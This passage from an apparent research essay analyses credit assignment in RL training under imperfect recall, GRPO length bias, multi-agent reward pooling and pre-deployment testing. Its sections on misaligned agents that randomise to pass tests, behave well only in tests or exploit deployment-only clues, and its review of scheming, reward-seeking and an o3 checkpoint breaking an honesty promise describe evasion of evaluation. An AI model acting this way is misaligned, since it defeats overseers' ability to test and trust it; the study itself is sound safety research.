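The approach fails when the response to the policy is discontinuous. Suppose the predictor reads p exactly and fills the box with 10 if p is at least ½, and two-boxing adds 5. The best policy is p = ½, which earns 12.5. A causal reasoner will accept this mixture only if her expected gain from one-boxing in case she is the prediction equals her expected loss in case she is real. If two-boxing adds 4 instead of 5, p = ½ is still the best policy, but the loss is smaller, so the same beliefs can't make the gain and loss equal in both cases.

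Self-locating beliefs in this framework are not allowed to depend on the payoffs, so no single rule handles both versions. Cooper and colleagues prove the stronger result that in some problems, no acceptable rule permits the only optimal policy. An acceptable rule assigns some credence to being any exact copy that may exist, lets the agent's choice influence that copy's action, and assigns no credence to situations that never arise.

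The approach also works only if the instances randomise independently. In another of their examples, an agent can pay 1 to take one of two boxes, or take neither. A predictor simulates her and puts 3 in the box the simulation doesn't take. If the simulation takes neither, the predictor fills one at random. If the draws are independent, the best policy is to choose a box by fair coin toss, which earns 0.5 on average. If the two instances always draw the same action, any box she takes is empty, so the best policy is to take neither. But if she is real and believes the simulation took neither, taking a box is worth 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so she abandons the policy.

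By direct calculation, a gradient learner comes to take neither box here, because every run in which it takes a box returns −1 and every other run returns 0. Shared random draws also change the result in Newcomb's problem. If the simulation and the real choice use the same seed, one-boxing always returns 10 and two-boxing always returns 5. The predictor in effect foresees the action itself, as in Meyer and colleagues' experiment, so an update that credits only the real decision has the correct slope of +5.

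### A test before deployment

A developer can run a policy in advance to decide whether to deploy it. In their 2026 benchmark, Tewolde and colleagues give a small example with an agent whose interests differ from the tester's. Before each of at most two tests, the tester runs the test with probability 4/5 and otherwise deploys the agent at once. Bad behaviour in a test ends the run with a payoff of 0. An agent that passes both tests is also deployed. In deployment, the agent gets a payoff of 10 for bad behaviour and 1 for good behaviour. It can't tell tests from deployment or remember earlier tests, so its policy is a single probability g of behaving well.

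The agent reaches deployment with no test with probability 0.2, after one test with probability 0.8·g·0.2, and after two with probability 0.64g². Its expected return is therefore

J(g) = (0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²)(10 − 9g) = 2 − 0.2g + 4.96g² − 5.76g³.

This derivation and the figures below are direct calculations. The slope is −0.2 + 9.92g − 17.28g², which is zero at g ≈ 0.021 and g ≈ 0.553. The planning optimum is to behave well with probability about 0.55, which earns about 2.43. Like the driver, the agent has to randomise to earn this much.

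At the optimum, the first test contributes +2.58 to the slope, the second +1.78, and deployment −4.36. What the agent learns depends on which of these terms the update includes.

| Decisions credited with the final payoff | Probability of good behaviour | Runs that reach deployment | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and deployment | 0.55 | 48% | 2.43 |
| Deployment only | 0 | 20% | 2 |
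| Tests only | 1 | 100% | 1 |

The tested instance never receives a reward for behaving well. Passing the test only allows a later instance to be deployed, and that instance receives the payoff of 10 or 1. An update that credits the test decision with that payoff trains the tested instance to act on the deployed instance's behalf. Under thirding, an instance following the optimal policy has about a 30% chance of being the deployed one.

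Crediting the tests doesn't make bad deployments rarer here. An agent at the optimum is deployed more often than one that always behaves badly, so it behaves badly in deployment in about 22% of runs, compared with 20% for the other agent. It also behaves well in deployment in 27% of runs.

Always behaving badly is a second local optimum, worth 2. Near g = 0, a small increase in good behaviour loses 1.8 per unit from deployments that skip the tests and gains only 1.6 per unit from passing a first test. A second test adds almost nothing, since an agent that rarely behaves well almost never passes twice. Average updates lead to this optimum only from policies that behave well less than 2.1% of the time. This is consistent with the benchmark results, where first-order methods found the global optimum in every testing problem with a known solution.

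### Screening and discipline

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, analyse what a developer can achieve by choosing the tests. In their model, the developer can't see whether the agent is aligned or misaligned. She gains G if a deployed agent behaves well and loses 1 if it behaves badly. An agent that isn't deployed gets 0. A misaligned agent gains R from behaving badly in deployment and loses 1 from behaving well there, so it would rather not be deployed than have to behave well.

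Suppose the developer deploys only agents that pass all N tests. A misaligned agent that behaves well with probability p then expects

pᴺ[R − (R + 1)p],

which is highest at p = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1). Two effects follow. The misaligned agent sometimes behaves badly in a test and reveals itself, which Chen and colleagues call screening. It also behaves well some of the time in deployment, because it can't confine its good behaviour to the tests, and they call this disciplining. The table gives both effects for R = 9, by direct calculation.

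| Number of tests | Probability of good behaviour on each occasion | Chance of passing every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.82 | 13% |
| 100 | 0.89 | about 1 in 100,000 |

More tests make the misaligned agent more likely to behave well on each occasion, but less likely to pass them all. Its probability of behaving well on each occasion can't exceed R/(R + 1), or 90% here, because above that level deployment would have negative value for it.

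If R is above 1/G, the developer can do better than removing misaligned agents. She can run a large number of tests and deploy any agent that behaves well in at least a set share of them, with the cutoff slightly below R/(R + 1). A misaligned agent then behaves well at a rate just above the cutoff and almost always reaches deployment, where she profits from it on average.

This plan requires her to commit to the cutoff in advance. If she expects to benefit from deploying even an agent she knows is misaligned, she has no reason to enforce the cutoff after the tests, and an agent that anticipates this has no reason to behave well. Chen and colleagues show that without commitment she can never do better than she would by deploying only aligned agents, though with enough tests she can get arbitrarily close to that payoff.

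Tests work better when the conflict of interest is milder. If the agent would rather behave well in deployment than not be deployed, as in Tewolde and colleagues' example, the developer can make it behave well all the time. With payoffs of 10 and 1 and N compulsory tests, the agent's best probability of good behaviour is 10N/(9(N + 1)), capped at 1, which it reaches at nine tests.

Chen and colleagues assume that the agent follows the planning optimum. A trained policy has the incentives they describe only if training credits its behaviour in tests with what happens in deployment. A learner credited only for its deployment decisions would behave badly everywhere and fail its first test, so the tests would screen it out very effectively without inducing it to behave well.

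### When the agent can tell a test from deployment

If tests look different from deployment, the single information set splits in two and the agent can use a different probability in each. In the example with payoffs of 10 and 1, its best policy, which returns 10, is to behave well in every test and badly in deployment. A gradient learner credited for both kinds of decision moves directly towards this policy. Test decisions raise only the probability of behaving well in tests, and deployment decisions raise only the probability of behaving badly in deployment, so their updates no longer oppose each other. In Chen and colleagues' model, aligned and misaligned agents then both pass every test, so the tests are worthless. Tewolde and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, in which software in diesel cars detected emissions tests.

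A developer could also try to hide which occasion is real from an agent that remembers every test, by running a random number of tests. If she can commit to this plan, it works as well as imperfect recall in the limit of many tests. Otherwise it fails, because on the last possible occasion the agent knows that it is deployed and behaves badly. A developer who expects this will deploy the agent only if she would have done so without any tests.

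Partial clues make testing less unreliable, provided that every clue the agent might see in deployment also keeps appearing in tests with at least some fixed probability. Chen and colleagues prove that enough tests then still screen out almost every misaligned agent. If the agent behaved well too often after every clue, deployment would have negative value for it. It must therefore behave badly fairly often after at least one clue, and over many tests that clue almost certainly appears often enough to expose it.

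A clue that appears only in deployment can defeat the scheme even if it is rare. Suppose a share δ of deployments contain some detail that no test reproduces. An agent that behaves badly only when it sees the detail passes every test, and its expected payoff is δR − (1 − δ). This is positive when δ is above 1/(R + 1). If R = 9, a misaligned agent gains from passing every test when more than 10% of deployments contain the detail, however many tests the developer runs.

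## How language-model training credits decisions made in separate contexts

In the testing examples, the agent's behaviour depended on whether training credited its test decisions with what happened later in deployment. Developers of language models face a similar choice about credit whenever one task runs over several contexts. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its context is the text it can see when it chooses the next token. In reinforcement learning, each token is an action and the context is the observation. A model that stays in one context for a whole episode has perfect recall, because the context still contains everything it has read and written.

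Many recent systems lack perfect recall. Some clear or summarise the context partway through a long task, so the model makes later decisions without the earlier text. Others run several copies of the same model in parallel, each with its own context. Strict absentmindedness is rarer, because exactly the same context must occur twice in one run. But the model uses the same weights in every context, and an update that changes its behaviour in one context usually changes it in similar ones, so the absent-minded driver is a useful limiting case.

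### Group-relative policy optimisation

A common training method for these systems is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each question, the learner samples a group of G responses from its current policy and scores each one, typically with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation),

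and every token in the response gets this same advantage. If we leave out a limit on how far the policy can move in one round, the update is

(1/G) · Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) · Σₜ Aᵢ ∇ log π(token t of response i | its context),

where Lᵢ is the number of tokens in response i.

This method is mostly REINFORCE. It credits each token with the return of the whole response, with no discount or learned critic, so it avoids the errors those two cause. The group mean used as a baseline includes the response's own reward, which multiplies the average REINFORCE update by (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size, but doesn't change its direction.

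The gradient of expected return does not include the division by Lᵢ. To see its effect, suppose the driver is a language model that writes one token at each intersection, "continue" or "exit", and loses its context between them. Exiting at the first intersection takes one token, and the other two possible runs take two. The contributions to the average update below omit the division by the standard deviation.

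| Run | Return | Tokens | Contribution to the slope in p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit at the first intersection | 0 | 1 | J |
| Continue, then exit | 4 | 2 | (4 − J)(1 − 2p)/2 |
| Continue twice | 1 | 2 | p(1 − J) |

With J = 4p − 3p², these add up to 2 − p − 1.5p², which is zero at p = (√13 − 1)/3, or about 0.87. The driver then earns about 1.21 instead of 4/3. Without the division by length, the sum is 4 − 6p, and p returns to 2/3. The policy at 0.87 also fails the causal/thirding test, since exiting is worth 1.86 to an instance following it, and continuing only 1.21. These figures, like the others for the driver in this section, are direct calculations.

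The driver continues too often because dividing by run length makes the penalty per token smaller for long failures than for short ones. When the driver continues with probability p = 2/3, the average return is 4/3, so exiting at once and ending at the motel are both below average. The update applies the full penalty to the single token in the run that exits at once, but gives only half weight to each of the two tokens in the run that ends at the motel.

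The error comes from combining the division with the baseline. Once the learner divides the gradient terms by a length that depends on its own actions, they no longer average to zero, so the baseline changes the average update. Division without a baseline would give 2 − 3p and leave the driver at 2/3, but only because the one-token run has zero reward.

Dividing by the standard deviation is less harmful here. In a large group it rescales every run's contribution equally, so it changes the step size but not the stopping point. But when training covers many questions, it also changes how much each question counts. If the model answers a question correctly with probability s, the standard deviation is √(s(1 − s)), and the update follows the gradient of 2·arcsin(√s) instead of s. A small change in the success rate therefore counts about five times as much at 99% as at 50%.

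### The case against dividing by length

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified both distortions in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. The division gives short correct answers a larger push per token than long ones, and long wrong answers a smaller penalty per token than short ones. With an advantage of −1, for example, each token gets −0.01 in a 100-token answer and −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. Researchers had often taken the growing length of responses during training as a sign that the model was learning to reason. Liu and colleagues argue that some of the growth may come from this bias.

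Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, removes the standard deviation and replaces the response length with a constant. They compared the two methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on competition mathematics. Responses grew longer under both at first, but under GRPO they kept growing even after reward began to improve more slowly. Dr. GRPO prevented this continued growth and made wrong answers to the test problems much shorter while maintaining reasoning performance.

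The problem is older than GRPO. Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source implementations they checked of PPO, another policy-gradient method, divided by response length even though the PPO formula doesn't. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where the division is harmless because every sequence has the same length. As with the missing outer discount, the code people ran implemented a different algorithm from the published one.

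*RL in Name Only?* (2025) gives the same explanation, and reports that a simpler fine-tuning method also produced longer outputs when it trained on wrong answers as well as correct ones. But at least one result obtained with GRPO doesn't depend on the bias. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) used the unbiased variant to repeat a comparison between training on correct answers and training on incorrect ones, and found the same trends.

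A common alternative is to divide by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token has equal weight. This total still depends on the sampled actions, but much less in a large group.

| The update is divided by | Driver continues with probability | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| The group's total tokens, with groups of eight | 0.683 | 1.332 |
| Each run's own tokens | 0.869 | 1.211 |

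### Training across a cleared context

In *MemAgent*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) train a model to answer questions about documents far longer than its context. The model reads the document in chunks of 5,000 tokens. At each step it sees the question, the next chunk and a memory of about 1,000 tokens, then writes a new memory to replace the old one. After the last chunk, it answers in a fresh context that contains only the question and the final memory.

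Only this last context produces an answer that can be scored. The reward is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Yu and colleagues subtract the group's mean reward and apply the result to every token the model wrote, in every context of the episode. The tokens written while the model read the third chunk are therefore credited with an answer written many steps later in another context. Following Liu and colleagues, they don't divide by the standard deviation. They also divide the update by the total number of tokens in the group. On the driver's road, this rule stops at 0.683.

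The training documents had about 60,000 tokens, but the method also worked well on much longer ones. The 7-billion-parameter version answered 81% of questions correctly on documents of 7,000 tokens and 72% on documents of 3.5 million, which take about 700 successive contexts. A model of similar size built for contexts of a million tokens scored 0% on documents of 896,000 tokens.

In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the agent chooses when to open a branch for a subtask and when to close it. While working in the branch, the agent sees the main thread up to that point and the branch's own steps. When it closes the branch, the system deletes those steps from its context and keeps only a short message about the outcome. Training updates the model on the tokens it wrote in the main thread and in all the branches, but not on the text its tools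 returned. It calculates each token's probability given the shortened context the model had when it wrote the token, as the score-function gradient requires.

All these tokens share the final reward of 0 or 1, but Sun and colleagues add penalties for particular contexts. Tokens in the main thread lose 1 when the thread fills more than half the context limit, except in turns that open a branch. Tokens in a branch lose 0.2 if another model judges that the branch strayed from its subtask. Tokens in a failed tool call lose 1. A token's total reward can't fall below zero, so the penalties have no effect in a failed episode. In a successful one, tokens in a branch judged to have strayed get 0.8 instead of 1, even if the extra work led to the right answer.

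On a test of 150 difficult research questions, the folding agent scored 42.0% before reinforcement learning, 56.7% after training with ordinary GRPO and 62.0% after training with the penalties added. Ordinary GRPO therefore accounted for 14.7 of the 20 percentage points gained.

*FoldAct* (Shao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) objects to treating a summary like any other action. A summary changes what the agent will observe later, so the distribution of observations depends on the policy, which the paper says violates a core assumption of reinforcement learning. This objection seems too strong for the exact policy gradient, because ordinary actions also change what an agent observes next, and the gradient accounts for this as long as the summary's tokens are credited with the rewards that follow. Unlike in Newcomb's problem, the environment here responds only to the text the model wrote, and not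 to the policy's probabilities.

The practical worry is more convincing, since a summary may be a small part of an episode's text and still determine much of what follows. Shao and colleagues compute separate losses for summary tokens and action tokens. A separate loss can strengthen a weak signal, but extra weight on one kind of decision can also change the policy that training converges to, as the missing outer discount did. If the driver's first intersection counted twice as much as the second, he would continue with probability 8/9 and earn 1.19 on average.

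### Parallel copies that training leaves out

An agent can also split a task among copies that work at the same time. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on the Kimi Team's open model, describes an orchestrator that creates sub-agents, gives each a subtask and combines their results. According to Kimi's announcement, the system can use up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps. The company has since released a successor, described in *Kimi K3* (2026).

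The sub-agents run on frozen earlier checkpoints of the model, and training doesn't update the model on the tokens they write. Only the orchestrator learns, and it treats the sub-agents' results as observations. Its reward is the quality of the final result plus two temporary bonuses, one for creating sub-agents and one for the subtasks they complete. Both bonuses shrink to zero during training. The first is there because the orchestrator otherwise tends to settle into doing everything itself, a local optimum that the team calls serial collapse. The second discourages it from collecting the first bonus by creating sub-agents with nothing useful to do.

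The Kimi Team gives two reasons for freezing the sub-agents: unstable training and ambiguous credit. Whether the final answer is correct doesn't show which sub-agents did well. In principle, the exact policy gradient still credits the right actions, because an action that helps will on average occur in better episodes, but averaging out the noise may take a great many episodes. Freezing the sub-agents removes that noise, but it also means they aren't trained for the swarm's result at this stage.

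The orchestrator's gradient is correct partly because the sub-agents are old copies, which don't respond to changes in the policy being trained. Suppose the driver's trained policy acts at the first intersection and a frozen copy, which continues with probability 2/3, acts at the second. Continuing at the first is worth 4 − 3 × 2/3 = 2, so the trained policy correctly learns to always continue. If the current policy acted at both intersections and training ignored the second decision, the driver would also learn to always continue, like the learner that recorded only the first decision of each run, but he would earn only 1. A live copy that training leaves out is part of an environment that responds to the policy, like the predictor in Newcomb's problem.

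### Own reward and pooled reward

If training does update all the copies, its designers must decide which reward to assign to each copy's decisions. For example, two copies of one policy might play a prisoner's dilemma, each cooperating independently with probability c.

| | Other copy cooperates | Other copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Suppose first that training credits each decision with the payoff of the copy that made it. Cooperating averages 2c and defecting averages 3c + (1 − c) = 1 + 2c, so the slope towards cooperation is −1 for every c. The policy learns to defect, and each copy receives a payoff of 1.

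If training instead credits each decision with the sum of the two payoffs, cooperating averages 4c + 3(1 − c) = 3 + c and defecting averages 3c + 2(1 − c) = 2 + c. The slope is now +1, which matches the true slope of one copy's expected payoff, 1 + c. The policy learns to cooperate, and each copy earns 2. Sharing weights is therefore not enough to make the copies cooperate. Any update that makes one copy more cooperative does the same to the other, but training each copy's decision on its own payoff does not credit the decision for that effect.

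An experiment in *s3* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this comparison. *s3* trained teams of four copies of a small language model. Each agent had its own history and could see another agent's findings only by reading a message from it. In one task, each agent received a private number, and the team succeeded if any agent submitted the full sorted list. Every token from a team's four agents received the same advantage, computed by comparing the team's reward with those of seven other teams on the same problem.

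With this pooled reward, teams succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 13% in a control where each agent was rewarded only for submitting a correct list itself. Sending a number helps only the other agents, and agents in the control increasingly read their messages before sending anything. Many eventually stopped sending. Under the pooled reward, about 80% of teams ended up with each agent broadcasting its number exactly once.

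The second task was to find the exit in a branching set of rooms. Agents succeeded at similar rates whether they were trained on their own rewards or on pooled rewards. Jha and colleagues explain that any agent can reach the exit alone, so reports from the others help it earn its own reward. This explains why agents read reports, but less clearly why they send them. They may send them partly because training for this task began with demonstrations that included messages, while training for the number task did not. Both comparisons rest on one training run per condition.

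The result also depends on which group's average reward is used as the baseline. If the two copies in a prisoner's dilemma formed their own group, pooling their rewards would give both the same reward, so every advantage would be zero. If each copy instead received its own payoff, subtracting the pair's average would steepen the slope towards defection from −1 to −1.5. Averaging over separate teams avoids both problems.

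Jha and colleagues pool rewards by taking the team's best outcome instead of the sum, so that a larger team doesn't count for more merely because of its size. This makes sense when one correct answer is enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, though, the expected value of the higher payoff is 1 + 4c − 3c², which is the driver's return plus 1. The copies would learn to cooperate with probability 2/3, because the team scores highest when one copy defects and the other cooperates. Each would earn 5/3 on average, instead of the 2 they would get if both always cooperated.

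The *s3* method still divides by length, but now counts all of a team's tokens. A failing team that writes more therefore gets a smaller penalty per token. The method also reduces the reward by up to 25% for the tokens a team uses, but only for successful teams, so the reduction doesn't offset the bias among failures.

### When identical copies share one reward

*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under certain conditions, no single copy can improve a pooled reward by departing from the shared policy. All players must receive the same payoff, and those who share a strategy must be interchangeable in the game. The shared strategy must also be a local optimum, meaning that no small change made by all of them together raises the payoff. It is then a Nash equilibrium, so no player can raise the payoff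 by changing strategy alone, however large the change.

The proof uses the same first-order reasoning as for the driver. If one player could gain by switching to action a, all of them could gain by each shifting a tiny probability towards a, because this almost never changes more than one player's action. The shared strategy would then not be a local optimum.

Players in different situations can still be interchangeable if each is equally likely to end up in any of them. The theorem also holds approximately when players' payoffs differ slightly. It doesn't cover copies in a prisoner's dilemma where each copy receives its own payoff, because those payoffs differ a lot.

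Emmons and colleagues illustrate the limits of the result with two self-driving taxis. One group of people needs to go home and another needs to go to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if both serve the same one. If the taxis must follow the same strategy, their best option is a fair coin toss, which earns 1.5 on average. Neither taxi can improve on this alone, since every choice is equally good against a coin toss, but together they could agree to split up and earn 2. A developer who has trained a shared policy to such a point gains nothing by training one copy further while the others stay fixed, because any improvement requires at least two copies to change.

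Optima that rely on coin tosses are also unstable. If one taxi starts to favour home even slightly, the other does best to always drive to work. Outside some degenerate cases, a symmetric local optimum that involves randomising stops being a local optimum once small joint changes can treat the players differently. In simulations, the best symmetric strategy found was a random mixture in 36% to 60% of randomly generated games, depending on the size of the game.

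The room-search task shows the same difficulty in language models. Every agent sees the doors in the same order, and teams without messages tended to start with the first door, so they did much worse when the exit was behind the third. Suppose four agents each have time to search only one of three branches. If they all choose the same branch, they find the exit a third of the time. If each chooses at random, they find it with probability 1 − (2/3)⁴, or about 80%. If they divide the branches among themselves, they always find it. Messages let them do this by giving the copies different observations, so that one policy can produce different actions. In the experiment, removing messages lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points.

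Emmons and colleagues also note that their theorem concerns mixed strategies, in which a player picks a complete plan at random before the game starts. A language model instead samples each token as it goes. The two ways of randomising are equivalent under perfect recall but not for the absent-minded driver, who can earn 4/3 only by randomising at each intersection. The theorem therefore fits parallel copies that keep their full histories better than it fits a model that loses its context partway through a task. For that model, the corresponding guarantee is Tewolde and colleagues' result on stationary points. That result applies only if training follows the true gradient, and the training that took the driver to 0.87 did not follow it.

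## Whose reward the trained policy serves

A policy's beneficiary is the instance, run or set of copies whose reward its behaviour raises. The point where training stops is not enough to identify it. The absent-minded driver shows that a policy at the planning optimum need not serve the whole episode, or all the copies that share it, and that a policy at a per-instance solution need not serve the single instance.

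### One policy, several beneficiaries

A driver who continues with probability 2/3 may have planned this at the bar, or he may be deciding afresh at each intersection, using either causal deviations with thirding or evidential deviations with double halving. All three methods lead to the same behaviour and use the payoffs of the whole run. In Tewolde and colleagues' formal definition, payoffs attach only to the end points of the game, so no instance has a reward of its own. "Per-instance" describes the position from which someone evaluates a choice, but does not specify whose reward they value.

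To model a selfish instance, we have to divide the return between the visits. Take the version of the road that gives a reward of 1 for passing the first intersection and 3 more for exiting at the second, and suppose each instance values only the immediate reward for its own action. With causal deviation and thirding, its expected reward is 1/(1 + q) for continuing and 3q/(1 + q) for exiting, where q is the current probability of continuing. These are equal at q = 1/3, where the expected return for the whole run is 1 instead of the maximum 4/3.

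Suppose the same selfish instance uses evidential deviation and double halving. A run that gets home gives its two visits rewards of 1 and 3, which average 2, and a run that ends at the motel gives them 1 and 0, which average ½. The instance expects 2p(1 − p) + ½p², which is exactly half of J(p), so it chooses p = 2/3. These results are direct calculations.

| How the instance evaluates a change | It values the whole run's return | It values only its own reward |
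|---|---|---|
| Causal deviation, thirding | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Evidential deviation, double halving | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Three of the four combinations reach the planning optimum, including one in which the instance values only its own reward. This agreement depends on every rewarded run having two visits. On the 1-0-2 road, a selfish evidential instance expects a reward of 1 whether it always exits or always continues, even though always continuing earns the run twice as much.

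The same ambiguity arises between copies. In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, a copy that values the pair's total payoff cooperates even if it treats the other's action as fixed. A copy that values only its own payoff also cooperates if it expects the other to choose as it does, because its payoff is then 1 + c, where c is their shared probability of cooperating.

### Identity and preferences as separate design choices

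Conitzer (2019), in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers have to decide where one agent ends and another begins, and that the answer can differ across aspects of a system. His example is a fleet of self-driving cars that receive the same software updates, perhaps based on data from one another. The fleet is in many ways one system, but an owner may still expect her car to put her safety first. The designers could have the cars share all their data but decide selfishly, or decide altruistically but limit what they share.

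Selfish decisions might even be better for everyone. Conitzer cites an argument by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan that people are unlikely to buy cars that don't give priority to their occupants. If self-driving cars are safer overall, selfish ones could prevent more deaths because more people would buy them.

Suppose two cars of the same make meet in a prisoner's dilemma, where driving defensively is cooperating and driving aggressively is defecting. Conitzer suggests there is something right about driving defensively "even from a selfish perspective", because the other car runs the same algorithm. A car that drives defensively may therefore be acting entirely for its own passenger. He doesn't endorse evidential decision theory in general, and thinks a better theory will probably have to start from restricted settings.

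The designer also chooses whether a system keeps its memory from one user to the next. Conitzer says that if the designer erases the memory whenever the system starts to work for a new user, we may think of the result as several agents. But the erasure doesn't determine whose interests each agent puts first.

### Credited, raised and pursued

The question of whose reward a policy serves can mean at least three things. It can mean whose reward the update credits, which we can find in the training code. It can mean whose reward the behaviour raises, which we have to test by changing the policy's action and measuring the effect on that instance, its run and the other copies. It can also mean what the policy pursues, if anything, which is a matter of whether something inside it represents a reward and selects actions because they are likely to increase it.

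The reward that training credits to an agent can differ from the reward its trained policy serves. In Newcomb's problem, REINFORCE credits an agent with its whole payoff, yet trains it towards the policy with the lowest payoff. In the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, the inner learner credited each action only with the present reward, but selection among learners often produced cooperation, which lowers the present reward and raises the next one. When training credits an agent's test decisions with its payoff in deployment, the tested instance's good behaviour raises a later instance's reward but never its own.

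The policies in these examples need not pursue anything. The driver's policy is a single number, with no representation of home, the motel or reward. It can still raise the run's return, so it has a beneficiary in the behavioural sense. Researchers disagree about whether a large neural network trained in the same way would come to pursue the reward that training credits.

### Does the credited reward become a goal?

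*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023) discusses models that understand how they are being trained and optimise for "reward on the episode". An "episode" here is roughly the period over which training actively pressures the model to optimise, which may differ from the usual meaning. On this definition, an episode's boundaries depend more on which rewards training credits to a decision than on how the training system divides its logs. A learner with a discount factor of zero has one-step episodes, however long its runs are. If training credits test decisions with the payoff in deployment, the deployed instance falls within the tested instance's episode.

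Training pushes against goals that sacrifice reward within the period the update credits. Suppose a policy sometimes gives up 1 unit of reward in the present run so that a copy in the next run gains 5. If the update credits only the present run, the slope of the credited reward with respect to the probability of sacrificing is −1, however large the later gain. Repeated updates make the sacrifice rarer, which is a reason to expect goals that stay within the credited period.

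Carlsmith limits the argument to the time before the model understands its training. After that, a model with goals beyond the episode may seek high reward for strategic reasons, for instance to keep training from changing those goals. He calls a model a schemer if it does this to gain power for itself or other AIs later. Such a model can maximise the credited reward in training while pursuing something else. Carlsmith gave a subjective probability of about 25% that a goal-directed model that understands its situation and is trained by standard methods would be a schemer.

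In 2025, Mallen and Shlegeris proposed a more general account, the behavioural selection model. It is a way to predict which patterns of thought lead to actions that cause training to keep those patterns. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three kinds of policy that training could favour equally. Fitness-seekers pursue reward, or influence in deployment, for its own sake. Schemers want that influence as a means to some long-term goal. Kludges pursue a collection of narrower things that led to reward in training, such as flattering the user.

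If only one behaviour is optimal in training, the best versions of all three produce it, much as several kinds of driver all choose 2/3. They can behave differently in deployment, where the opportunities differ from those in training. According to the post, the model also leaves out reflection and deliberation, which might turn out to be the main influence on an AI's motives.

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) makes the best-known objection to expecting reward-seeking. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. He argues that policy-gradient training is unlikely to produce one by default, because a reward only strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. If a robot gets a reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its ability to recognise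 rubbish and its tendency to pick it up. Training strengthens thoughts about the reward only if the robot already had them and they helped produce the action.

Turner argues that selection for high reward doesn't show that a trained agent pursues reward, because training selects equally for everything that goes with high reward. If the agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. He also points out that evolution selected humans for genetic fitness without making them pursue it as such.

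In the comments, Paul Christiano argued that an agent with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to get more reward by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour the first approach over time. He thought an agent would plausibly learn to value the task itself only if reward and task completion matched perfectly in practice. Steve Byrnes replied that the two may match well enough in the first few examples for the agent to start valuing the task. If the agent is then capable enough to control its situation, it may avoid experiences that would change what it values.

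Lukas Finnveden's comment seems to identify the main issue, which is how often reward and task completion differ. He found Byrnes's story plausible if they differ only in extreme cases, such as when the agent seizes control of the reward. The story is less plausible when small differences are common, as in training on human feedback, where an agent can nearly always get slightly more reward by working out what the human will score highly. Programming tasks with incomplete tests have the same problem.

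People also dispute how far Turner's argument extends to other kinds of training. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* reports the writer Gwern's counter-argument that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Turner noted that he hadn't yet analysed language models trained on text before reinforcement learning. Their training text discusses reward and graders, so they may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen.

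Even if a model learns to pursue reward, it needn't distinguish its own reward from that of other copies. When several copies always receive the same pooled score, the goals "raise my score" and "raise the team's score" lead to the same actions throughout training. Turner's point about red objects then applies to these two goals, because selecting for either one equally selects for the other.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

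*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests whether a language model's beliefs about reward influence its actions. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A model that does what its users want behaves the same as one that does what its grader rewards whenever users want what the grader rewards, so the researchers created cases where these differ.

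The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One set said, for example, that the grader preferred one style of Python code and users preferred another, while the other set said the reverse. The documents described what each party wanted, but not how AI models behaved. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks. If each copy wrote code in the style its documents said the grader preferred, the model was favoring the grader's preferences over the users'. To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

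They applied the method to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model from a capabilities-focused training run without safety training. Across 14 programming evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader on average, while their preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. The model could complete another task only by breaking its promise to be honest.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards task completion | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty |
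|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Both figures for the early checkpoint were well below its rate before the fine-tuning. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent regardless of which preference they described, so the difference between the columns is more informative than either figure alone.

This is stronger evidence than a model's own account of its reasoning, because changing the belief changed the action. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader could shift its behaviour and lower its reward in training. Together, these results are evidence that reward plays some part in what trained language models represent and act on, but they don't establish that any of the models is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. The study's definition covers both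 models that value the grader's approval for its own sake and models that want it as a means to something else, and the method can't distinguish between them.

The study also doesn't show whose reward the models seek. Its documents varied what the grader rewards, not who receives the score. The same technique could compare a model that believes its grader scores each copy separately with one that believes the grader pools the scores of all copies. If only the second helped other copies to its own detriment, that would be evidence that it pursues its own score.

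### Cases that would separate the hypotheses

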